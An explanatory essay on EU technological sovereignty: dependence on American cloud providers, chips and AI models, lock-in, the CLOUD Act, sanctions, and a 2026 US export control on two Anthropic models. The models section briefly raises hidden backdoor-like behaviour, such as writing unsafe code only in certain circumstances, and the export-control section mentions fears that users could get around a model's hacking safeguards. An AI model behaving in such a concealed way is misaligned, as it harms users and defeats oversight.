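# Europe's dependence on foreign AI models, cloud services and chips as a sovereignty risk

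## The argument that technological dependence erodes European autonomy

European governments, hospitals and companies buy most of their advanced digital technology abroad. AI processors come largely from American designers and Asian factories. Three American companies supply most of the cloud computing, and American developers have built most of the large AI models. A supplier that a state cannot do without may gain some influence over its decisions, so EU policy documents treat these purchases as a political risk as well as a missed industrial opportunity.

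Two terms recur in the debate. Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to act on its own decisions in matters it considers vital, without needing another power's consent. Technological sovereignty is the ability to develop, control and scale the technologies that an economy and a state depend on. The best-known diagnosis of Europe's weakness in these technologies is *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the European Commission's request.

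### Chips, cloud and models

An AI service depends on three layers of technology. The bottom layer is chips, mainly graphics processors, which can do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The middle layer is the cloud, where companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out computing power over the internet. The largest of these companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. The top layer is the foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses.

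When a doctor asks an AI service to summarise a patient's notes, the program on the doctor's screen sends the text to a data centre. Chips there use the model's parameters, the billions of numbers fixed by training, to calculate the summary piece by piece, and it comes back a few seconds later. Because every request relies on the model, the cloud service and the chips again, using a model differs from importing a machine tool, which a factory buys once and then owns.

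Many companies that sell AI work only at the top of this structure. The *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes chatbot apps that run on models from OpenAI or DeepSeek, and notes that their makers lack control over how the product behaves and over the supply of the underlying model. An open-weight model changes this, since anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines without involving the developer in daily operation. Users still depend on the chipmaker, though its leverage takes longer to have an effect.

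### What counts as sovereignty

A German hospital might use an American model to draft discharge letters. The model would run in a Frankfurt data centre owned by an American company, and no patient record would leave Germany.

A European hospital can keep its data in Europe and still depend on American companies for the AI service that uses them. The model's developer can raise the price, retire the version that the hospital tested, or close the account, and the data centre's owner has similar control over the computing. Both companies are subject to American law, so the US government could reach the service through either one. Encrypting the stored records and keeping the keys is worth doing, but it would not keep the service running if either company withdrew.

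If the hospital moves to an open-weight model on its own servers, nobody abroad can stop tomorrow's discharge letters, because the hospital already has the chips and the model's parameters. It is still far from self-sufficient, since the chips are American designs made in an Asian factory. A foreign ban would hurt later, when the servers wear out or the model has fallen behind. The hospital has gained control and time but not the ability to develop the next model, so it only partly meets the full definition of technological sovereignty. Self-sufficiency is a much stricter test, and the United States fails it too. Draghi points out that America, like Europe, relies on Asia for most of its chip fabrication.

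Running a model in the basement may also give the hospital worse letters at a higher price than using the American one. Competitiveness is a matter of productivity and incomes, and foreign technology can raise both. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, calls reducing dependence "only half the challenge", because economists often trace Europe's slow growth to businesses that adopt new technology too late (CER, 2026). A rule that steers hospitals away from the best tools could make Europe more sovereign but less competitive. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that policymakers promise everything and prioritise badly because they are reluctant to face this trade-off.

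If thousands of hospitals, tax offices and banks depend on American technology, that dependence could influence EU policy in a way that one hospital's paperwork would not. When the EU considered a trade measure that Washington opposed, ministers would have to ask what might happen to those services. If they dropped the measure because they feared disruption, the EU would lose some strategic autonomy even though no service had been cut off.

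### The argument in six premises

Policy documents rarely spell out each step from dependence to remedy. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. Europe relies on foreign suppliers for chips, cloud services and AI models.
2. It could not replace them quickly.
3. Foreign governments or firms can restrict the service, inspect what passes through it, or raise its price.
4. They might do so.
5. The harm to Europe would be serious.
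6. European capacity would reduce that harm, or the chance of it, at an acceptable cost.

Premise 1 alone proves little, since Europe imports many goods, such as coffee, without depending on any one supplier. A purchase becomes a dependence when premise 2 also holds, usually because of lock-in, the cost and delay that keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's cloud, for example, cannot switch quickly. Moving from premise 3 to premise 4 requires showing that a supplier would cut off European customers, not only that it could. An American company that did so would lose their money and frighten its other customers.

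The first five premises describe a danger, while the sixth is about a remedy and needs its own evidence, because it could be false even if the other five are true. The EU might pay for a European cloud and move the hospital onto it, but the hospital could still be renting the same American model, which the US government could still withdraw. Or the remedy might work but cost more than the harm it prevents.

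Draghi describes the price of independence as an "insurance cost", and the comparison can be made exact. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious cut-off and *H* the harm it would do. Suppose that European capacity lowers these to *p′* and *H′* and costs *C* a year. On expected losses alone, the capacity is worth buying when

*pH − p′H′ > C*.

With invented figures of €100 billion for the harm and 2% for the chance each year, the expected loss is €2 billion a year. Capacity that halves the harm and leaves the chance unchanged saves €1 billion a year. If it costs €5 billion a year, it is a poor purchase, even though premises 1 to 5 are all true. If the chance were 20%, the same capacity would save €10 billion a year and be a good purchase. The formula is crude because it leaves out the benefits of new European companies, the costs of weaker tools, and the value of insurance. People insure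 their houses for more than the expected loss, and governments may reasonably do the same against a catastrophe. Even so, the result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows, and on whether the new capacity really lowers *H*.

Draghi argues that the value of having an alternative rises steeply in extreme scenarios, and he cites the loss of Russian gas. He acknowledges the usual drawback, which is that Europe would stop buying from the most efficient supplier.

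### Draghi's selective case

Draghi starts with growth. EU labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. He blames most of the decline on digital technology, where Europe neither produced the big internet companies nor spread their tools through its economy. Without the main technology sectors, the gap in annual productivity growth between 2000 and 2019 shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, with 0.8% for the United States and 0.6% for a sample of ten EU countries. Draghi regards even this gap as close to zero, because the EU as a whole grew a little faster than the sample.

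He attributes this to a vicious circle in which European investment stays in mature industries such as cars, new technology companies struggle to grow across a fragmented market, and the promising ones leave. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States. EU companies received 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, while American companies received 61%. The same weakness therefore causes both slow growth and reliance on imports.

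Draghi's evidence suggests, if anything, that Europe has used too little digital technology, whoever made it. It does not show that the imports cause the slow growth. He therefore wants low trade barriers with the United States, to guarantee access to the latest AI models and processors.

His advice on the cloud follows the same logic. It is "too late", Draghi writes, for the EU to develop "systematic challengers" to the American giants. The investment would be too large, and it would draw money away from sectors where Europe has better prospects. He makes an exception for the sovereign cloud, a cloud service designed to limit foreign control over data and operations (how much it must limit is a matter of dispute). Europe should keep a competitive industry of its own for that market, which he associates with security and encryption. To get there he proposes:

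- EU-wide security rules under which European providers can use the hyperscalers' newest technology while encryption and certain services stay ring-fenced
- binding standards for what public bodies buy
- an open transatlantic market for everything outside the sovereign segment

Draghi can accept the first five of the six premises for the whole cloud market, but he accepts the sixth only for the sensitive part of it.

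Even there, the protection is partial. *Draghi competition report*, an account by the German technology news site Heise, quotes Draghi's assessment of "secure" clouds that local companies run together with hyperscalers. The local partner controls security and encryption, but the core technology still comes from outside the EU and vulnerabilities remain, so Draghi ranks these clouds as Europe's second-best option. If the Frankfurt hospital moved to one, a European company would hold its encryption keys, but its service would still depend on American software.

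Draghi is equally selective about the other layers. He thinks EU ownership of large chip foundries may be unrealistic for now and prefers to support chip design, factories in selected segments and advanced packaging. For AI, he would let companies that train models use more of the supercomputers that the EU and participating states buy and run through the EuroHPC joint undertaking, and he would promote AI in ten industries, including cars, energy and pharmaceuticals. He had reason to be wary of competing directly, because the cost of training the most advanced models had been doubling or tripling every year for eight years and he expected it could reach $10 billion by 2030.

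Draghi offers less support for premise 4 than his later reputation for foresight on sovereignty might suggest. He does warn that coercion is a more immediate risk than a sudden collapse of trade, because pressure on individual dependencies could split the member states. But his main examples are Chinese control of minerals and Russian gas, and he recommends more trade with the United States. He was writing in September 2024, almost two years before Washington's 18-day export control on two Anthropic models, and citing him against American suppliers goes beyond what he wrote.

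Critics have also challenged his remedies. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, objected that he measures the digital industries too narrowly, at 5.5% of EU output, and so concentrates on hardware and infrastructure even though digital technology matters in every sector. This is a serious objection to any plan that focuses on the number of European data centres and ignores who will use them.

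*EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) proposes European supply at every layer from chips to software and AI, a much broader goal than Draghi's. It calls for €300 billion of investment over a decade, though it too describes full self-sufficiency as "neither feasible nor desirable".

### The JRC's Generative AI Outlook

The JRC's June 2025 report (Abendroth Dias et al.) gives the argument much thinner support. Its 162 pages cover copyright, schools, hospitals, children's rights, jobs and many other subjects, and the passage on "Ownership and dependencies" takes up about two of them, including charts. Elsewhere, the report says in a key message that the EU should "reduce dependencies" by investing in research and innovation, recommends open-source models as a way around lock-in, and mentions sovereignty a few times in passing. Neither the executive summary nor the conclusions raise foreign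 dependence. A disclaimer states that the contents are not necessarily the Commission's position.

The EU ranks second to China in academic publications on generative AI, but it files only 2% of the patents by the JRC's count. It is home to 7% of the organisations active in the field, against 60% for China and 12% for the United States. Abendroth Dias and colleagues, who report these figures, caution that the United States remains the centre of commercial development, so the number of organisations is a poor guide to power. The EU's disadvantage is clearer in computing. In the list of AI supercomputers they use, a single American machine, xAI's Colossus, had up to 200,000 chips, while all the EU's machines together had 122,000.

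Ownership figures can understate Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Abendroth Dias and colleagues class an organisation as foreign-owned when a shareholder outside the EU holds more than half of it. By that test, 12% of the EU's generative AI organisations are foreign-owned, and Americans own 49% of those, or roughly 6% of the total. These low shares make Europe look fairly independent, but they don't show whose technology European organisations run on. A start-up in Lyon with French shareholders counts as European-owned even if its only product is a thin layer over an American model, and a Frankfurt hospital that only uses AI would not normally appear in the data.

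Abendroth Dias and colleagues expect that narrowing the computing gap would take "significant investments", but they do not estimate the amount or how much dependence it would remove.

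## How dependent Europe is at each layer

Two things determine how much a dependence matters: how long a European customer could carry on after its supplier stopped, and how long it would need to replace that supplier. A cloud provider can stop its service within minutes, and a large customer may need years to move to another. A developer can withdraw a hosted model just as fast, but for routine work the customer can often find another within weeks. Nobody in Europe can currently replace the best AI chips, but chips already installed keep working for years.

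### Cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), a press release from the American market research firm Synergy Research Group. Synergy counts rented computing and storage, platforms on which customers build their own software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. It excludes finished software that runs over the internet, such as Microsoft 365. The figure also covers the United Kingdom, one of Europe's two largest cloud markets, so it is not strictly an EU figure, although *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, uses it as one.

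European providers have about 15%, and smaller American and Asian companies have the rest. Other documents give the European share as 13%, or as 10% in 2020. The figures seem inconsistent mostly because Synergy publishes a new release every year or so. Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* reported the 2021 release, and TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reported the next one.

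| Synergy release | European share in 2017 | Latest European share | Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27% | "well under 16%" | 69% |
| 2022 | 27% | 13% | 72% |
| 2025 | 29% | 15% in 2022, steady since | 70% |

The 13% and the 15% are therefore for the same year. Synergy's figure for 2017 also rose by two points between releases, so the firm probably revised the whole series, perhaps by reclassifying some revenue. The 10% is harder to explain because it does not fit a series that was still somewhere below 16% in mid-2021. IE University also gives European companies "barely 10%", but it does so next to a share of the global market for rented infrastructure, so the number may describe a different market. The best current figure is 15%. The Commission repeated it in a draft text in June 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026), so even the newest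 official number is based on data more than a year old.

European providers lost market share even though they more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, thinks they cannot catch up with the leaders because American providers invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter. The same three companies took 67% of cloud spending worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), so European buyers are not unusual in favouring them. The main difference between Europe's position and America's is that all three are foreign to Europe.

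European buyers can choose European cloud providers. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts to groups led by Post Telecom, Proximus, StackIT and Scaleway, which suggests that European providers can satisfy a demanding public customer. The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, or at most €30 million a year on average, in a market of more than €60 billion. Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems told journalists that demand for its sovereign cloud had more than quadrupled since mid-2025, but without a starting figure it is unclear how large that demand is. European alternatives remain "a fraction of the size" of the three big American providers, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026).

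### How lock-in builds up

Suppose the Frankfurt hospital starts by renting plain virtual machines from an American provider. These behave like ordinary computers, so the hospital could move them to a French provider in a few weeks. Then its programmers add the American provider's other services, including a database that backs itself up, a login system and a service that sends alerts to the wards. Each saves months of work but uses commands that work only on that provider's cloud. After five years the hospital's software is full of these commands, and leaving means rewriting and retesting that code while doctors keep using the system.

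The hospital has also accumulated a lot of data. Copying a petabyte of scans over a one-gigabit line takes about three months. A faster line shortens that to days, but the hospital still has to keep the old and new copies synchronized until the changeover. Providers have also charged customers for moving their data out. The EU's Data Act restricts these charges and, from January 2027, will ban them for customers switching providers.

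The hospital's technicians have trained on one company's tools and would be slower and more likely to make mistakes on another's. Software licences can also discourage switching. A company that sells both software and cloud services can charge more for the software when it runs on a rival's cloud, so the hospital's total bill could rise even if it moved to a cheaper cloud provider.

Suppliers can profit from this dependence. *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), by the French economics consultancy Asterès, draws on interviews with the heads of IT at six large French companies. They reported price rises of about 10% a year, which Asterès attributes to the fact that a company struggles to make suppliers compete once it has adopted a service. Some of the increases came with extra features, but customers had not asked for most of these.

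Lock-in isn't inevitable, however. A witness told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that online income tax returns still run on Oracle's database software, as they have since the early days of the web, because replacing it would be slow and costly. The tax administration never adopted Microsoft's office software, though, and has avoided the American hyperscalers through its own technical choices. An Assemblée nationale inquiry found a similar split across French ministries, which get most of their specialised applications from French suppliers but depend on three American companies for the underlying software. Premise 2, that Europe could not replace its suppliers quickly, is strong for organisations that have already built on a hyperscaler's own services and much weaker for those still choosing a supplier.

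### Chips

Europe makes 8–10% of the world's chips, a share that has been stable since the 1990s, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026). That share includes the simple chips in cars and washing machines, so it overstates Europe's position in AI, where Europe makes almost none of the advanced processors. The European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* put the dependence of both the EU and the United States on Asia for chip production at up to 75–90%.

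Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors used for AI but owns no chip factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Europe's control of this step may give the EU a means of retaliation, but it does not give it chips, because making them also requires a factory and thousands of engineers who know how to run it.

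A European buyer that lost access to Nvidia could try AMD or Google, but both are American and rely on TSMC. Buying from Huawei would mean depending on China instead. Switching to any of these suppliers would also mean moving away from CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools for its own chips, so buyers face lock-in at the chip layer too. A European factory able to make leading AI processors would take years to build and more years to get running well.

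A European data centre full of Nvidia chips shifts the dependence from cloud services to chips. The same would be true of the planned AI gigafactories, very large sites for training and running advanced models, if they bought American processors. An American cloud company could not switch the service off, because a European operator would run it. But the operator would still need foreign chips to expand and to replace the ones that fail.

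That is a real improvement, because a ban on new deliveries does not affect chips already installed. Suppose a fifth of a data centre's original chips wear out or become too inefficient to run each year. With no new deliveries, it would have four-fifths of its capacity after one year and two-fifths after three. Customers whose needs were growing, as they usually are in AI, would run short sooner. Still, the operator would have time to ration computing, buy second-hand equipment or wait for a political settlement, whereas a customer whose cloud account closed overnight would not.

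### Models

For models, the gap in quality matters more than market share. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. Europe's main contender is the Paris company Mistral, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Size alone does not show how good a model is. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the American leaders.

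Coding tests give a rough idea of what a buyer gives up by choosing an open-weight model. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, The Rundown AI reported. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two other coding tests. A software company would notice the difference between 65% and 85% every day, but a hospital drafting discharge letters might not, since that work is much easier and a model from some months ago could probably do it.

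A hosted model stops working for a customer as soon as the developer closes the account. The developer of a downloaded model may change the licence, remove the file from its website or go bankrupt, but it cannot delete the copy on a hospital's server. The developer's nationality therefore matters much less once the model has been downloaded. Ergo and Claude are both American, but a hospital that had downloaded Ergo could go on producing letters whatever Amazon or the US government decided.

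To run the copy, the hospital would need a server with several high-end chips, or access to a European cloud that has one. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, far more than one chip's memory can hold. Smaller open-weight models need less hardware.

Access to the next version is not guaranteed either, since Mistral, Amazon or a Chinese developer could keep it private. Engineers can test a downloaded model and cut it off from the internet so that it sends no data abroad, but they cannot inspect its parameters to rule out hidden behaviour, such as writing unsafe code only in certain circumstances. A buyer worried about foreign influence has reason to take that risk seriously with a Chinese model, even if nobody can withdraw the model.

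Replacing the model is often the easy part. Many services accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can switch the hospital's software to a different model in an afternoon, though the doctors then need some weeks to check the letters. Premise 2 is therefore weak at this layer for routine work. It holds for customers who need a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, because no European company offers one as capable.

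### "Over 80%" imported

Advocates of technological sovereignty often claim that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology. The earliest version appears to be in the Commission's 2023 report on the Digital Decade, which put foreign reliance at "over 80% of digital products, as well as for services, infrastructures, and intellectual property". Read strictly, the 80% covers only products. The Commission did not explain how it arrived at the figure. The nearest footnote cites Timmers's *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe* (2022), but it follows the next sentence, which is about chips.

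People have since changed what the number refers to as they repeated it. The European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* applies it equally to products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Blancato applies it to services, infrastructure and intellectual property but leaves out products, the only category the Commission had clearly applied it to.

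The 80% figure may come from the Digital Dependence Index in *Digital Autonomy?* (Mayer and Lu, 2022), which covers a similar mix of hardware, software and patents, but this is a guess. On the index's scale from 0 (self-sufficient) to 1 (wholly dependent), Germany scored 0.82 in 2019, France 0.84 and Italy 0.86. If the index is the source, the 80% is an average of trade flows, patents and the market shares of products such as phones, browsers and search engines, rather than a share of imports. The index also compares each country with the rest of the world, so a German purchase from the Netherlands counts as foreign. Of the 23 countries it covers, 19 score 0.8 or more, including Japan and India, so heavy dependence is normal for a modern economy.

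A survey of German companies comes closer to a useful measure because it asked how long they could survive without digital imports. Roughly half expected to last no more than a year, according to MyBusinessFuture's *Tech-Branche fordert mehr Digitale Souveränität in der EU*. But the companies were imagining the loss of every foreign laptop, phone, chip and program at once, which no single government could cause.

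### €264 billion and half a million jobs

Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues write that roughly €264 billion a year flows to foreign cloud and software vendors, and that keeping 15% of it could create around 500,000 jobs in Europe by 2035. Both numbers come from Asterès, which carried out its study for Cigref, an association of large French users of digital technology. It reached the €264 billion in four steps:

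1. The six heads of IT put cloud and software at about 2.2% of their companies' turnover. Asterès assumed half that rate for small and medium-sized firms, which gives €66 billion for France.
2. France accounts for 16% of the EU economy, so the EU total is about €400 billion.
3. The interviews suggested that 83% of this goes to American companies, or €330 billion.
4. Asterès assumed that 80% of the value arises in the United States, which leaves €264 billion.

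On these figures, European companies pay American vendors €330 billion, of which 80%, or €264 billion, benefits the American economy. Asterès describes the 80% share as the least certain part of the calculation. If it were 60%, the estimate would fall to €198 billion. The estimate also leaves out spending by households and public bodies, such as ministries and public hospitals.

Asterès checked its €400 billion figure against outside estimates of the European market, which ranged from €300 billion to €550 billion, so the order of magnitude is plausible. However, a member of the EuroStack group told the Assemblée nationale that a third of the total is cloud, which would be nearly €90 billion. Synergy puts the entire European cloud market, including British customers and European suppliers, at only €61 billion, so Asterès must be using a much broader definition of the cloud.

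Trade statistics don't help settle the amount. Officially, the EU had a surplus of $145 billion in digital goods and services in 2024, because American companies book much of their business in Ireland. *Digital trade trap?*, by the Vodafone Institute and the University of Bonn, excludes Ireland and finds a combined deficit of $350 billion for 2022 to 2024, or about $117 billion a year. That correction is crude, and it still misses money that leaves Europe as the profits of American subsidiaries. Asterès thinks most of the money leaves this way.

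The jobs figure is weaker. Asterès estimated 463,000 jobs, which the Parliament's study rounded up to 500,000. Fifteen per cent of €264 billion is €39.6 billion, or about €79,000 of yearly sales for each of the 500,000 jobs. That is revenue, not the wage or the cost of winning the customers, and nobody has estimated that cost here. Only 211,000 of the 463,000 jobs would be in cloud and software. The rest would be at suppliers, or in the shops and restaurants where the new employees spent their pay.

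Many of these people would otherwise have had other jobs. A programmer who joins a European cloud company may leave a bank or carmaker that then cannot fill the post. Asterès acknowledges in a footnote that its model leaves out such shifts between sectors. When it compares the new jobs with the wider economy, it assumes that total EU employment stays flat, so every job gained in the cloud is a job lost elsewhere. Europe might still benefit if the new work were more productive than the old, but the benefit would be higher productivity rather than half a million extra jobs. The calculation also excludes any loss to customers who end up with a more expensive or weaker service.

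Even an accurate import bill would be a poor measure of vulnerability. China accounted for 76% of the EU's deficit in digital goods between 2020 and 2023, but laptops already in use would keep working if China stopped selling new ones. By contrast, France's online tax returns and local government accounts rely on Oracle software that costs the tax administration €8.5 million a year, about 0.003% of Asterès' total.

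## How a foreign government or supplier could use the dependence

The US government can order the Frankfurt hospital's American suppliers to stop serving the hospital or to hand over its data. It can also threaten a cut-off to get a concession. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) criticises Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, for blurring the distinction between the power to shut off a service and the power to obtain data. The two powers rest on different laws, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the other.

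It is therefore easy to establish that foreign governments or suppliers can restrict or inspect what Europe uses (premise 3), but harder to judge whether they would (premise 4) and how much it would hurt Europe (premise 5).

### Access to data

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, requires American providers to produce data they control even when it is stored abroad. Suppose US prosecutors suspect that a company selling scanners to the Frankfurt hospital has paid bribes, and they want its emails with the hospital. They get a warrant from an American judge and serve it on the hospital's cloud provider in the United States. (Prosecutors need a warrant for the content of messages but only a subpoena for other data, according to Microsoft's report on government demands.) The provider's lawyers check the warrant and may contest it. If the warrant stands, the provider copies the emails from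 the Frankfurt data centre, and a secrecy order may forbid it to tell the hospital.

US intelligence agencies can separately obtain data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel providers to secretly help it monitor foreigners abroad. That authority lapsed in June 2026 during a dispute over its renewal, but collection under existing certifications continues into 2027. The agencies can also tap foreign networks without a provider's help, which moving to a European cloud would not prevent.

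Chavez cites Microsoft's transparency report for the second half of 2025, in which the company disclosed that it had handed over a European business customer's content. Nobody outside government can say how common this is, because companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges and after a delay.

In a better-known Dutch case, Microsoft gave the US House of Representatives emails and minutes that named civil servants at two Dutch regulators in May 2026, according to NL Times' *Microsoft accused of leaking Dutch civil servants' names to U.S. government* (2026). The officials were applying the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal online content that Washington regards as censorship. Dutch News' *US tech firms share Dutch regulator officials' names with senate* (2026) instead names a Senate committee as the recipient, and Meta as a second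 source of names. A brief item, *Netherlands* (2026), describes the documents as Microsoft's own correspondence with the regulators, which Congress had subpoenaed. The case therefore probably had nothing to do with the CLOUD Act. If that description is right, a European cloud would not have protected these officials, because anyone who writes to an American company leaves a copy with it.

### What a hyperscaler's sovereign cloud protects

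Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell sovereign clouds. EU residents operate Amazon's, which is managed separately from the rest of its cloud. Microsoft offers European oversight, encryption keys that the customer holds, and a promise to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft had to stop those operations. Google's strictest version can run with no outside connection.

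If the hospital holds the only encryption key, a warrant served on the provider yields only scrambled files. This protects archived scans well but discharge letters less well, because a patient's notes must be in readable form on the provider's machines while the AI model summarises them. Confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed-off part of the chip, is reducing this exposure for models that answer requests, but Chavez considers it incomplete, especially for large-scale training. Encryption also leaves most metadata exposed, such as who used the service and when.

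A sovereign cloud would mainly give European customers more time if the US ordered a cut-off. A sanctions order overrides any contract, so the American parent company would have to obey. A European subsidiary may not protect customers either. The US government could extend an order to subsidiaries and sue the parent in the US, according to *Get over your X*, a plan for reducing reliance on American technology from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A disconnected system that European staff already know how to run is therefore better protection than a provider's promise to go to court.

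### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a US president can declare an emergency and block dealings with named foreigners. An American company that continues to serve them breaks the law. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

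Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and the prosecutor had to move to a Swiss provider, according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, went further, telling British MPs that the disconnection was "the ICC's decision" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

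These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the court disconnected its own prosecutor to keep everyone else's email working, Microsoft could truthfully say that it never suspended the court's service. Either way, a sanction on one person put the whole court's email at risk.

The International Criminal Court decided in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk. But legal scholar Benjamin Thorne warned in *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (University of Reading, 2025) that the court's system for managing evidence may remain a critical vulnerability.

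Other European institutions could face the same choice. The Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on European officials who implement the Digital Services Act (Rudolph, 2025, *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How*). If it sanctioned an official at a Dutch regulator, the regulator might have to cut off that official to keep its own email.

### The June 2026 export control

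Export controls can apply to products as well as people. The Export Control Reform Act allows the US Commerce Department to restrict American technology based on its destination, its use or the user's nationality.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, had been on sale for three days. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a limited group of cybersecurity users. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said other public models had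 similar abilities.

That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic served all its customers from one shared system, where enforcing a nationality rule was impractical. Many requests come through other companies' software, whose users don't log in to Anthropic directly. A programmer in Ohio and a colleague in Munich might use the same company account. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

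Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as the department's letter called them (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A European power company that wanted to use the model to find security flaws in its own systems had to wait. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

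Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) reported the first alarmed responses from European politicians on 13 June. A day later, the Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At that week's G7 summit, allied leaders reportedly discussed a way for vetted allies and companies to regain access.

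Neither Bove nor Chavez gives a figure for the harm to European users, but it was probably small. Few customers could have built anything essential on a three-day-old model, and most could go back to the one they had used the week before. The main exceptions would have been companies whose software switched to the newest model automatically, a risk that Greenberg Traurig raises in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The same order would do more harm if hospitals had relied on the model for a year, and far more if it covered all of a developer's models at once.

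A government can also keep a model from foreigners without a formal order. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved, at the administration's request. This did not interrupt any European services because none were using the model yet.

### Rationed chips

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips some of them could buy. EU members fell into different tiers, and CEPA's *US and European Economic Prosperity Starts With Tech* names Poland and Estonia among the restricted allies. A data centre in a favoured EU country could have ordered chips far more freely than one in Warsaw, which would have had to compete for a limited supply.

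The rule was meant to stop chips from leaking to China. ECFR notes that the administration that issued it did not want to punish the restricted countries or negotiate with them. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule. It still suggests that the danger is not limited to Donald Trump, because a president on good terms with Europe was willing to ration chips to part of the EU.

### Bargaining pressure

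A government can put pressure on another country without ordering a supplier to do anything, as long as that country cannot replace the supplier and believes the government might use its power over it. According to ECFR, American officials threatened to shut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, unless Kyiv agreed to a minerals deal. Without any order from Washington, SpaceX also restricted how Ukraine could use Starlink, which it could do because it controlled the service and set the terms.

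A foreign government can sometimes do harm just by proposing a restriction. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalised the measure. The bank was already in serious trouble, so the proposal does not fully explain its closure.

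Trump has used tariffs, and the promise of relief from them, to seek weaker EU digital rules. This shows that he is willing to put pressure on European law, but not that he would use cloud services to do it. Successful pressure is also hard to observe because it causes no outage. The list of actual cut-offs may therefore understate the problem, though this does not justify assuming that hidden threats are common.

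### Capacity and intent

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) argues that Europeans have misread the June order. In Reiners's view, the administration reacted hastily to an alleged security flaw with the only tool it had. If it wanted to coerce its allies, there would be less self-destructive ways than ordering America's most profitable companies to shut off their services.

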